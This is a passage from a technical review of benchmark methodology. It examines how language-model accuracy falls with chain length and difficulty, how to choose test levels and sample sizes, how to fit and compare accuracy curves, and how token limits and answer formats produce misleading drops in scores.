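If step accuracy was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one per 1,900. Newer models have since replaced them, so these rates don't show current limits.

The search method was a binary search, which depends on the curve being smooth. It tries a length, moves up if the model passes and down if it fails, and halves the remaining range each time. If the curve crosses 80% more than once, the search could settle on any of the crossings. The leading models also attempted only 20 to 50 problems at each length, which leaves a margin of error of 11 to 18 percentage points around 80%.

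When Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of steps the same but divided them into turns differently, accuracy changed in ways that depended on the model. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma3-12B did best with very short or very long turns and badly with those in between. A chain length of 1,000 therefore doesn't fully describe a multi-turn task.

### Changes of method and gaps in size

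Raju and Netrapalli attribute Gemini 2.5 Pro's irregular accuracy on ordinary addition to the model switching methods. A model that adds short numbers one way and long numbers another has a separate accuracy curve for each method, and its measured accuracy jumps from one curve to the other when it switches.

Suppose a model adds numbers of up to 12 digits in one go, and its accuracy falls from 99% at four digits to 60% at 12. For longer numbers it works column by column, and its accuracy rises to 95% at 14 digits. If the model switches between the methods unpredictably, the curve will be ragged across the lengths where it uses both.

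Their prompt with a prescribed procedure has the model list the digits of each number, reverse the lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, handle the carries and reverse the result. It omits the word "addition" to avoid triggering methods learned in training. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell gradually from about 95% at ten digits to 50% at about 46 digits.

This is good support for the explanation, but besides changing the method, the new prompt made the models write down the result of every stage. That could have made their work more reliable whether or not they had been switching methods before. The 50% length rose from 20 to 27 digits for Flash and from 19 to 36 for DeepSeek R1, although neither had shown signs of switching. A more direct test would be to sort Gemini's responses to the original prompt by method and plot a curve for each.

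A typo in the worked example of some early addition prompts is an unlikely cause. The published data for both Gemini models combine responses from before and after it was corrected, but Flash's curve was still regular, and accuracy was similar with and without the typo.

The multiplication task is further evidence that a prompt can move the whole curve. A second version of the prompt has the model label each digit with its place in the number, multiply the labelled digits, and then assemble the result. Raju and Netrapalli expected the labels to help the model find the right digits among many similar ones. Flash's fitted 50% length rose from about 8 digits to 17, above the 12 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the original prompt.

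A sharp drop can also come from large gaps between the available problem sizes. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a framework for generating algorithmic problems so that models cannot have memorised the answers. With such problems, it helps to check how much more work each size requires than the one before. In Sudoku, for example, the smallest grids with square boxes are 4×4 and 9×9, which have 16 and 81 cells. If a model filled each cell correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it would complete 72% of the small grids and 19% of the large ones. Grids with rectangular boxes provide sizes in between. The same model would complete 48% of 6×6 grids and 27% of 8×8 grids, so the apparent sharp drop would become a gradual decline.

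### Distractors that help and harm

Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 models on CogniLoad, using all 140 combinations of its three settings and up to 100 puzzles for each. Accuracy fell as puzzles got longer, and only GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 50% at 250 statements. Accuracy also fell steadily for almost all models as intrinsic difficulty rose, with 12 models below 50% by level 5 of 10.

Many models did worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant, and better when the share was lower or higher. Kaiser and colleagues attribute this U-shaped curve to a trade-off, since a higher share means fewer distractors to ignore but more updates to carry out.

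Two competing effects are not quite enough to explain the shape. Suppose every relevant statement carries one fixed risk of error and every distractor another. Replacing distractors with relevant statements would then either raise accuracy all the way or lower it all the way, depending on which risk was larger. There are at least two ways to get a dip in the middle:

- The risk per statement may depend on the mixture. Deciding whether a statement applies to the person of interest may be hardest when both kinds are common.
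- The average may combine different kinds of puzzle. If relevant statements are the greater risk in some puzzles and distractors in others, one group's accuracy falls as the other's rises, and their average can dip in the middle.

Plotting the curve separately for each puzzle length and difficulty level would help to tell these apart.

Length and intrinsic difficulty also interacted for 17 of the 22 models. Puzzles that were both long and intrinsically difficult reduced accuracy by more than the separate effects would predict. A length curve measured on easy puzzles may therefore have a different shape on hard ones. Kaiser and colleagues detected no such interactions for GPT-5 and o3, perhaps partly because these models made fewer mistakes, which makes an interaction harder to detect.

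### A formula that fits one task and misses another

Chapra and colleagues fitted the formula p^N to five models on their three tasks, with 40 problems at each of ten lengths. They report that it explains more than 90% of the variation in accuracy on the grid and variable-tracking tasks, with no systematic errors. Their published accuracies support this better for some combinations of model and task than for others.

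The formula fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well on variable tracking. With a fitted step accuracy of 98.7%, it predicts an overall accuracy of 94% at five steps, 72% at 25 and 52% at 50. The observed accuracies were 98%, 80% and 55%. On the grid task, Claude and DeepSeek's chat model had almost the same fitted step accuracy, 92.9% and 92.4%, but quite different curves.

| Steps | Claude, observed | Claude, fitted | DeepSeek, observed | DeepSeek, fitted |
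|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| 10 | 25% | 48% | 43% | 45% |
| 15 | 15% | 33% | 23% | 31% |
| 20 | 8% | 23% | 10% | 21% |
| 25 | 20% | 16% | 23% | 14% |
| 35 | 15% | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| 45 | 15% | 4% | 3% | 3% |

The formula fits DeepSeek's accuracy reasonably well, but it overestimates Claude's at every length up to 20 steps and underestimates it at 35 and 45. Across all ten lengths, it explains only about a quarter of the variation in Claude's accuracy, which drops quickly and then stays near 13% from 15 to 50 steps, with no clear downward trend. Sampling error is large with 40 problems, so the rise from 8% to 20% between 20 and 25 steps could be chance. The gap at ten steps, where Claude's accuracy was 25% against a predicted 48%, is harder to attribute to chance.

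The fitted p^N curve misses the early points because the fitting method must also account for Claude's several successes at 45 or 50 steps. Those successes would be almost impossible if step accuracy were low enough to match the early drop, so the fitted value is higher. The plateau may occur because some sequences of grid operations are much easier than others. Mistakes that cancel out may also contribute, since 21% of Claude's correct answers on this task followed an earlier mistake.

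The third task, about alliances and rivalries, was so difficult that it barely produced a curve. Models failed 1,953 of 2,000 attempts. Claude did best, with 35% accuracy at five steps and 5% at ten. Chapra and colleagues give Claude's 50% horizon as 4.7 steps and say that this matches the length at which observed accuracy crosses 50%. But they tested nothing shorter than five steps, where Claude was already well below 50%. If accuracy per step were constant, the five-step result alone would put the horizon at about 3.3 steps. Testing problems with one to four steps would have shown where accuracy crosses 50%.

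All five models in this study were chat models without extended reasoning. The plateau on the grid task may not appear in reasoning models, which are more likely to check intermediate results.

### Which tasks have smooth curves

Repeating one simple operation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a smooth difficulty curve. GSM-∞ mixes explicit and hidden operations in networks of many shapes, yet accuracy still declines regularly. Averaging over many different problems may help. The grid task uses the same few operations at every length, but Claude's curve on it flattens out.

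A consistent method has better support, because the addition experiment changed the instructions while keeping the model and the type of problem the same. But designers do not always have to prescribe the method, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had regular curves on list reversal and binary addition without being told how to do either. Ordinary addition is far more common in training data than binary addition, so the model may have learned several ways of doing it. If so, familiar tasks are the most likely to need a prescribed method.

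Smooth curves also tend to come from parameters that add work without changing the rest of the problem, such as the number of steps in a chain or the number of terms in a sum. Changing the share of relevant statements in CogniLoad instead trades one kind of work for another, so there is little reason to expect accuracy to move in one direction. The same can happen with chain length if each new step replaces filler.

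Differences in sample size make the studies hard to compare. Near 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for Raju and Netrapalli, 10 for Laber and colleagues, who used 100 problems per size, and 15 for Chapra and colleagues, who used 40. A 12-point dip would stand out in the first study but could easily pass for noise in the third. Widely spaced difficulty levels can also hide a dip, since a curve with only two or three points between 90% and 10% accuracy will look smooth whatever happens between them.

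## How to test whether difficulty rises predictably

A designer can avoid small samples and badly spaced levels by planning the test before running it. The designer first chooses the levels and decides how many problems each one needs, then checks that accuracy falls from level to level, compares possible shapes for the accuracy curve, and forecasts accuracy at levels not used in the fit. Few benchmark papers do all of this. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

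### Choosing levels from a pilot

The most informative levels are those where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A small preliminary run shows roughly where they are. The designer can start at five steps and keep doubling the chain length, with about 20 problems at each level, until accuracy is close to zero.

Suppose the model solves 12 of 20 problems at 40 steps. If step accuracy is constant, it is about 0.6^(1/40), or 98.7%, and the 50% horizon is about 54 steps. But with only 20 problems, the true accuracy at 40 steps could be from 39% to 78%, which puts the horizon between 29 and 112 steps. Estimating step accuracy from all the pilot levels together is therefore better.

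The designer can then choose chain lengths by their expected accuracy, using the horizon formula, k = ln(accuracy) / ln(p).

| Expected accuracy | Chain length if p = 0.99 | Chain length if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 105 |
| 70% | 36 | 356 |
| 50% | 69 | 693 |
| 30% | 120 | 1,203 |
| 10% | 229 | 2,301 |

Difficulty levels that suit one model can be useless for another. On the chain lengths in the middle column, a model with a step accuracy of 0.999 would fall only from 99% to 80% accuracy. Comparing the two models requires levels across the whole range, including several that both models attempt.

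Five levels also leave wide gaps. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a model's performance changes only within a range of difficulty that contains no test problems, running the existing problems more often can't reveal the change. Repeated runs at the same five levels would therefore miss a dip that falls entirely between 120 and 229 steps. The designer can add a few lengths between the existing levels, such as 90 and 170, or draw lengths at random from the whole range.

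The main run should use new problems. The pilot results determined the levels, so reusing the pilot problems would carry the pilot's chance errors into the final curve.

### How many problems each level needs

If a model solves a share a of N problems, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(a × (1 − a) / N)

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. At 50% accuracy, the margin is about 20 percentage points with 25 problems, 10 with 100, 7 with 200 and 5 with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems.

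This formula is unreliable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. A model that solves all 20 problems at the easiest level gets a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual intervals on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 problems, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer problems it did so less often. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can compute, or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20, and from 0% to 7% for none out of 50.

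Telling two levels apart takes more problems than measuring one. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* uses a standard approximation for the number needed at each level:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × μ(1 − μ) / δ²

Here μ is the average of the two accuracies and δ is their difference. The 1.96 limits the false-alarm rate to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the paper (2026), detecting a difference of five percentage points required about 1,600 responses at each of two difficulty levels.

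| True accuracies | Problems per level |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | about 95 |
| 60% and 50% | about 390 |
| 55% and 50% | about 1,560 |

With 100 problems per level, a designer can usually distinguish neighbouring levels whose scores differ by 20 points, as in the pilot table. Levels with closer scores are still useful, even if no two neighbours differ significantly, because a curve fitted to all the levels combines their data.

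### New problems or repeated runs

A designer who can afford 200 responses per level could run 200 problems once each or 40 problems five times each. The choice depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Some problems are easier than others, so a different set of problems would give a different score. The model may also answer the same problem correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

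(B + W/R) / N

B is the variance in success probability between problems, and W is the average variance between runs of the same problem. Adding problems reduces both terms, but adding runs per problem reduces only the second.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much results vary between problems and between repeated runs of the same problem. They gave 99 recent coding problems to 16 models, with five runs for each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, differences between problems accounted for about 74% of the variance of a single result. Running each problem an unlimited number of times instead of once would have narrowed that model's margin of error by only 14%.

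For the choice above, the same split at 50% accuracy would give a margin of error of 7 points with 200 problems run once each and 14 points with 40 problems run five times each. A designer who treated the 40-problem set as 200 independent results would report 7 points, half the correct margin.

The split between variation across problems and variation across runs can't be inferred from another benchmark's results. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions for agents that use a scientific simulator, reports that GPT-5.1 switched between right and wrong answers on 59% of the questions over four runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend estimating both kinds of variation in a pilot with two or three runs per problem. But if new problems cost nothing, as is usually the case for synthetic benchmarks, their formula makes it best to run each problem once, whatever the split.

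To compare two models, Wang recommends giving both the same problems and analysing the difference in their results on each one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models near 50% accuracy would have to differ by about 11 points to reach significance if the analysis ignored the pairing. With pairing and several runs averaged, a difference of 2 to 4 points would be enough. Repeated runs help more when comparing two models because subtracting one model's result from the other's removes much of the variation in problem difficulty, and most of the remaining noise comes from differences between runs.

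### Checking the order of the levels

Before fitting a formula, the designer should check that accuracy falls as the parameter rises. The Cochran–Armitage trend test is a common choice, which gives each level a score, such as 1 to 5, and checks whether the share of correct answers rises or falls with that score by more than chance would explain.

A trend test can give a significant result even if difficulty doesn't rise at every level. *LatentMD* (2026) applied the test to a kind of Markdown formatting error at four levels of nesting. From the simplest level to the most complex, Qwen3-7B made the error in 53.7%, 13.2%, 47.0% and 52.6% of cases. The upward trend was highly significant, although the error was slightly rarer at the most complex level than at the simplest. A difficulty curve with a deep dip in the middle could also pass the test.

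Isotonic regression fits the data as closely as possible with a curve that never moves in the wrong direction. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it on individual questions, with models ordered along the axis. For a difficulty curve, the method starts with each level as its own block. Wherever accuracy rises from one block to the next, it merges the two and gives both their average, repeating until no rises remain.

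| Chain length | 10 | 36 | 69 | 120 | 229 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 92% | 71% | 48% | 55% | 12% |
| Isotonic fit | 92% | 71% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 12% |

The rise from 48% to 55% is the only violation. With 100 problems per level, it is about one standard error and could easily be chance, but with 1,000 it would be about three and would need an explanation. A designer can test all the levels at once by simulating many sets of results from the isotonic fit, with the same number of problems per level, and counting how often the violations are at least as large as the observed ones.

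Finding no significant reversal is weak evidence that difficulty rises predictably if the samples are small. With 25 problems per level, a true rise in accuracy from about 45% to 60% would be statistically significant less than one time in five.

The designer should also fix the expected direction in advance. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested how models' preferences changed across seven ordered tiers of statements, using several measures of order, one of which accepted a trend in either direction. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored well on that measure but seldom had the tiers in the expected order, because its trend ran strongly in the wrong direction.

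### Comparing shapes

Once the order looks right, the designer can fit several candidate curves, such as an exponential, an exponential with a floor, and a sigmoid. The fit should find the parameters that make the observed number of correct answers at each level most probable. This method gives larger samples more weight and works even when a level has no correct answers. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of accuracy fails in that case because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

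Several curves often fit equally well. The three below are an exponential with p = 0.99, an exponential that approaches a floor of 5%, and a sigmoid in log length with β = 1.3. All three pass through 50% at 69 steps.

| Curve | 10 | 36 | 69 | 120 | 229 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| Exponential with 5% floor | 90% | 69% | 50% | 31% | 13% | 5% | 5% |
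| Sigmoid in log length | 92% | 70% | 50% | 33% | 17% | 7% | 3% |

Up to 120 steps, the curves differ by at most about three points, which is less than the margin of error with 200 problems per level. A designer who tested only that range could report an excellent fit for any of them, so telling them apart requires longer chains. At 1,000 steps, the exponential predicts about one success in 23,000 attempts and the sigmoid about one in 33. At 229 steps, 200 problems would be enough to distinguish the exponential from the sigmoid fairly well, but not from the exponential with a floor.

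### Forecasting untested levels

A curve with more parameters can follow the noise in the data, so its fit to the points used for fitting is a poor guide to how well it predicts. A better test is to remove whole levels, fit the curve to the rest and predict accuracy at the removed levels. Removing random problems instead would leave every level in the data, so the curve would not be tested at lengths left out of the fit.

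Expected log predictive density is a score for such forecasts. For each removed level, the fitted curve assigns a probability to every possible number of correct answers. The score is the sum, over the removed levels, of the log probabilities assigned to the numbers of correct answers actually observed, and scores closer to zero are better.

Suppose the model solves 40 of 100 problems at a removed level.

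| Forecast accuracy | Probability of exactly 40 correct | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 7.5% | −2.6 |
| 30% | 0.85% | −4.8 |
| 10% | practically zero | −33.6 |

Even a perfect forecast of 40% would score only −2.5, because chance spreads the results over many possible counts. The score penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the fit leaves a range of plausible curves, the calculation averages the probabilities across them before taking the logarithm, so a forecast that reflects this uncertainty is penalised less than a precise wrong one.

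Laber and colleagues used this score to compare their common and separate floors. On addition, the common floor scored −199 and the separate floors scored −212, so the common floor gave the actual results about 24% more probability on average across the 60 combinations of model and problem size. But they removed one combination at a time, so the fit could usually use the same model's results at slightly smaller and larger sizes. The score therefore mostly measures interpolation between tested sizes.

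A harder test is whether the curve predicts accuracy at lengths beyond those used to fit it. With the five levels from the pilot table, a designer could fit the curve up to 120 steps and forecast accuracy at 229. An accurate forecast would support extending the curve to about twice the longest length used in the fit. It would provide little evidence about accuracy at 2,000 steps, where the model might use a different method or run out of tokens.

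An assumption that hardly matters within the range of the data can largely determine a forecast beyond it. Laber and colleagues used the same set of responses to make two estimates of how the decay scale on the bracket task grows with the number of parameters. The exponent was 0.69 with a common floor and 0.07 with separate floors. For a model with ten times as many parameters, the first estimate predicts a decay scale about five times as long, while the second predicts one only 17% longer.

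### Crossing chain length with output size

To find out whether chain length and output size affect difficulty independently, a designer can run a crossed grid, which tests every combination of several values of each. In the running example, the largest output size can't exceed the shortest chain length, so the grid could use chain lengths of k = 50, 75 and 100 and output sizes of m = 1, 25 and 50.

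If all errors are independent, accuracy is p^k × w^m, where w is again the chance of writing an item correctly. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(accuracy) = k × log(p) + m × log(w)

Log accuracy is then linear in both k and m, and adding 49 items lowers it by the same amount at every chain length. The corner cells of the grid would look like this with p = 0.99 and w = 0.998.

| | m = 1 | m = 50 | Second divided by first |
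|---|---|---|---|
| k = 50 | 60.4% | 54.7% | 0.907 |
| k = 100 | 36.5% | 33.1% | 0.907 |

The longer answer reduces accuracy by the same proportion, about 9%, at both 50 and 100 steps, as expected if errors are independent. The drop in percentage points is smaller at 100 steps (3.4) than at 50 (5.6) because accuracy is already lower there, not because output size matters less on long chains.

The usual test for an interaction adds one more term:

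log(accuracy) = a + b × k + c × m + d × k × m

Here a allows for failures unrelated to either parameter, and d is zero if the two error sources multiply. In a two-by-two grid, we can test whether d is zero by dividing one row's ratio by the other's and checking whether the result is 1. If the bottom-right cell were 20% instead of 33.1%, its row's ratio would be 0.55, only 0.60 times the ratio in the row above. With 200 problems per cell, chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

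A result below 1 could mean that long answers make the steps less accurate, or that the reasoning and the answer compete for the same token budget. A result above 1 could mean that the same problems are hard in both ways, so writing errors often fall on problems the model has already failed. Dropping truncated responses before the test would distort the comparison, because the cells with long chains and long answers would usually lose the most responses.

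Measuring an interaction takes many problems. With 200 problems per cell, an accuracy anywhere from about 24% to 45% in the bottom-right cell would not be clear evidence against independent errors. Detecting a drop from 33% to 26.5% with 80% probability would take about 940 problems per cell. Using the same chains for both output sizes helps because it removes some of the differences between problems.

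The running example also makes w hard to estimate. With w = 0.998, output size halves accuracy only at about 346 items, and an answer that long requires a chain of at least 346 steps, which this model would complete only 3% of the time. The designer can estimate w more precisely with list reversal, where long answers don't need long chains, and then check whether that estimate predicts the accuracies in the grid's columns. If it doesn't, writing an item may be harder in one task than in the other.

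### Whether the order holds across models

A smooth curve for one model doesn't show that the parameter measures difficulty in general, because another model might do better on the supposedly harder problems. The designer should therefore test models of very different strength.

*GRADS* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, October 2026) reports such a check. GRADS is a system of language-model agents that write research questions from large collections of records. It sets difficulty by depth, the length of the longest chain of inferences in which each step is needed for the next. Easy questions have a depth of up to three, medium ones four or five, and hard ones at least eight. The table gives average scores, from zero to one, on easy, medium and hard questions, in that order.

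| Records | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects on GitHub | 0.78, 0.72, 0.52 | 0.42, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.19, 0.10, 0.07 |
| Particle physics | 0.72, 0.45, 0.37 | 0.38, 0.28, 0.17 | 0.31, 0.21, 0.14 |
| Computer security | 0.73, 0.67, 0.56 | 0.45, 0.34, 0.27 | 0.19, 0.13, 0.12 |

The score falls from easy to medium to hard in all nine cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that the order of difficulty depends on the questions, not on the model answering them. The evidence for the three broad bands is good, but the nine results are not independent. The models answer the same questions in each collection, so an unusually hard batch would lower all three scores.

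Each band also had only 20 questions. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error for a difference between two bands would be about 0.19, which is larger than many of the gaps in the table. Depth is a much weaker guide to scores on single questions. Its rank correlation with the strongest model's scores was −0.45, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their check is partly circular. The same graph of evidence defines a question's difficulty and supplies the material for writing it, and language models decided which steps were necessary. Their comparison with other generators is still useful because it shows that asking for harder questions does not guarantee getting them. When they asked another system, TaskCraft, for easy, medium and hard security questions, the model scored 1.00, 0.63 and 0.80.

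#### Estimating difficulty from the answers

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates difficulty without relying on the designer's label. The simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The probability that a model solves a problem is 50% if its ability equals the problem's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. A computer finds the set of abilities and difficulties that best explains all the models' answers. The share of models that fail a problem is a less reliable measure of difficulty, because it depends on which models were tested. A problem that half of a weak group fails is probably easier than one that half of a strong group fails.

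Sun and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, used this method to study how a benchmark's problems are distributed by difficulty. For most of their 25 benchmarks, they estimated difficulty from 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. They rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from zero to one. Eight benchmarks had a gap of at least a tenth of the range with no problems in it. Large benchmarks can have such gaps too, and the largest gap in HumanEval covered 16.5% of the range. Generating more problems can fill the gaps in a synthetic benchmark, provided its parameter controls difficulty.

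The distribution of chain lengths also affects how models rank. Suppose model A solves 95% of short chains and 20% of long ones, while model B solves 85% and 40%. On a benchmark with 80% short chains, A leads by 80% to 76%. With equal numbers of each, B leads by 62.5% to 57.5%. Reporting accuracy at each chain length avoids this dependence on the designer's mix.

A and B both do worse on longer chains, but a single ability score per model cannot describe their results. In the formula above, the model with the higher ability has a better chance on every problem, so two models' curves cannot cross. If measured curves cross by more than sampling error allows, the models differ in more than overall ability, though the order of difficulty may still hold.

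To test a difficulty parameter with this method, the designer can estimate each problem's b without giving the fitting program its chain length k, then plot b against k. b should rise steadily with k. The scatter among problems of the same length shows how much their difficulty depends on other things. *Zipbench* (2026) found that the problems within each benchmark had broadly the same order of difficulty for 20 models, which differed mainly in how far up that order they could go. For contrast, it gives an extreme hypothetical case in which two models have the same score, but one solves only the odd-numbered problems and the other only the even-numbered ones.

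Difficulty rankings are less likely to match across models when a benchmark varies two parameters. In Raju and Netrapalli's results, the arithmetic chain was harder than list reversal for DeepSeek R1 but easier for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A generator that combines chain length and output size into one difficulty level could therefore order its problems correctly for one model and incorrectly for another.

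## Failures caused by token limits and answer formats

The tests described so far grade each response only as right or wrong, so several different kinds of failure all score zero. Most of these failures become more common as problems get longer. Measured accuracy can therefore fall on longer problems even when the model carries out each step as reliably as it does on shorter ones.

### Four outcomes scored as wrong

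Suppose a problem from the running example asks for all 300 values of a chain. Each of these responses would score zero:

- Truncation: the model has worked out 240 values when it reaches the token budget, so it never writes an answer.
- A shortened answer: the model writes the first 20 values, three dots and the last value, then stops of its own accord.
- A parse failure: the model lists all 300 values in a table, but the answer reader looks for the keyword CHAIN and a list in square brackets.
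- A wrong answer, properly given: the model lists 300 values in the right format, and one of them is wrong.

Only the last is direct evidence of a mistake in the steps or in writing out the values. A shortened answer fails to follow instructions, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could have worked out the missing values.

The simplest way to detect truncation is to check the stop reason that many model services return with each response. *templar* (2026), which describes a system for writing radiology report templates, tested five models without setting an output token limit. Four still stopped because of length, after 11,541 to 21,623 tokens, and left incomplete JSON, so a limit can apply even when the user sets none.

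A response can also break off without reaching the limit. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) calls a response truncated if its reasoning section never closes. After one kind of fine-tuning, Olmo-3-7B gave truncated responses on 41.8% of chemistry problems, nearly always because it ran out of tokens. On GSM8K, 55.1% of responses were truncated, but only 0.4% reached the limit. In the other truncated responses, the model produced its end-of-text marker in the middle of its reasoning, which a larger token budget would not fix.

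A larger token budget would not help a model that is stuck in a loop. *LongWeave* (2025), a benchmark of long-form writing, reports that smaller reasoning models often failed to end their reasoning and repeated large chunks of the input until they ran out of tokens. A designer can search the end of each truncated response for repeated passages and count these cases separately.

Shortened answers are easy to detect when the output size is known, because a program can count the items. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), a model writing a 40-chapter story skipped from chapter 10 to chapter 40 and wrote that it had finished. Checking only the last chapter would have missed the gap.

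### How a shared budget creates a false cliff

Reasoning length varies between problems of the same difficulty. Suppose it follows a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of responses are between 0.61 and 1.65 times the median length. If the answer itself is short, the share of truncated responses is

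1 − Φ(ln(budget / median) / 0.5)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. With a budget of 32,000 tokens and a median of 20,000, ln(1.6) / 0.5 is 0.94, and about 17% of the curve lies above that. The table assumes that the model gets 95% of problems right at every length, provided it can finish.

| Median reasoning length | Truncated, 32,000-token budget | Accuracy | Truncated, 64,000-token budget | Accuracy |
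|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 94% | 0% | 95% |
| 20,000 | 17% | 79% | 1% | 94% |
| 40,000 | 67% | 31% | 17% | 79% |
| 80,000 | 97% | 3% | 67% | 31% |

With the smaller token budget, accuracy drops from 79% to 31% when the median length doubles from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens, although the model reasons equally well at both lengths. Doubling the budget shifts the whole accuracy curve, so the same drop occurs at twice the median length. If mistakes in the reasoning steps caused the drop, a larger budget would not move it.

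If reasoning length is proportional to chain length k, doubling k doubles the median reasoning length. Reasoning length may also grow more slowly. With an exponent of 0.55, typical of what Laber and colleagues measured on list lookup, the problem must become about 3.5 times as large to double the reasoning length, so the misleading drop in accuracy caused by the token limit is spread over a wider range of problem sizes.

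Output size has a similar effect because the answer and the reasoning share a token budget. An answer of 10,000 tokens leaves 22,000 for reasoning. Truncation then rises from 17% to 42% for chains with a median reasoning length of 20,000 tokens, but only from 1% to 6% for chains with a median of 10,000. A crossed grid would show this as an interaction between chain length and output size.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of the token limit by testing Qwen3-8B on the same 1,319 GSM8K problems under different limits, with extended reasoning switched off.

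| Token budget | Truncated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of responses finished, yet 51.6% were marked correct. At least 10.8% of responses were therefore cut off but still marked correct, probably because the model had already given its answer and was still writing when it reached the limit. With extended reasoning on and the same limit, the model used all 256 tokens for reasoning and wrote no answer, but accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the answer reader picked up numbers from the unfinished reasoning.

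A token budget that is ample for easy problems can be too small for hard ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, truncation stayed below 1% for all eight models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On the harder problems of AIME, a mathematics contest, the four reasoning models hit the limit in 7% to 11% of cases. Truncation of this kind would mostly lower scores at the hardest levels, making the difficulty curve steeper.

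Models also differ in how well they perform under a tight token budget. *Broken Chains* (2026) cut the tokens available for AIME problems to between 10% and 70% of the best amount for each setting. At 10%, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved none of the problems, while Grok solved 83%. Gemini did better with no reasoning (67%) than with a truncated chain of thought (17%). A ranking made under a tight limit may therefore partly reflect how well each model tolerates the limit.

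Switching off extended reasoning can stop truncation. *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of national and language differences in models' answers, got complete answers from glm-5.1 only about 23% of the time at first, and about 95% with reasoning off. This was a reasonable fix for a study of what models say about history, but in a test of long chains it would remove the ability being measured, so the designer should raise the token limit instead.

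### Splitting accuracy into its parts

If truncated and unreadable responses score zero, accuracy is a product of three shares:

accuracy = share finished × share readable × share correct among those read

The share readable is out of the finished responses. The table gives an example with short and long problems.

| | Short problems | Long problems |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 98% | 60% |
| Readable, among those finished | 99% | 90% |
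| Correct, among those read | 80% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 42% |

Accuracy falls by 36 points, but accuracy among the answers the program could read falls by only two points. On a logarithmic scale, where the three factors add up, having fewer finished responses accounts for 80% of the drop, unreadable answers for 16% and wrong answers for 4%. The wrong answers include shortened answers in a valid format. A designer can measure these separately by splitting the last factor into the share of readable answers that contain all m items and the share of those that are correct.

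The last factor is not a clean measure of reasoning. The problems that the model finishes may be the easier ones, which would raise it, or the model may sometimes finish early because it has given up, which would lower it. The 80% and 78% are therefore not enough to conclude that the steps are almost as reliable on long problems.

The number of missing answers limits how large this bias can be. On 1,000 long problems, the model gave 421 correct answers, 119 wrong answers, and 460 responses with no readable answer. With enough tokens and a perfect reader, accuracy would be 42% if all 460 were wrong and 88% if all were right. For the short problems, the same limits are 78% and 81%. The range for long problems is too wide to tell whether the steps became less reliable.

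Researchers treat missing answers in different ways, and their choice can change the score more than switching models does. For the 1,000 long problems, counting missing answers as wrong gives a score of 42%, while leaving them out gives 78%. If each question had four options, replacing the missing answers with random guesses would give about 54%.

Laber and colleagues stop generation after 75,000 tokens and give zero to any response that has not closed its reasoning by then. Because missing answers count as wrong, the small models, which often gave none, fell towards zero on long bracket strings instead of levelling off near 50%, the score expected from guessing. For example, a model that guesses but gives a readable answer only 40% of the time scores 20%.

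Even with a limit of 75,000 tokens, truncation may have contributed to the failures on the longest sums. By the version of the length formula that predicted best for addition, the smallest model's correct responses would average about 18,000 tokens for 100 numbers and 73,000 for 500. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the model solved almost no problems of that size. However, accuracy had already collapsed at 100 numbers, where the typical correct response was far below the limit.

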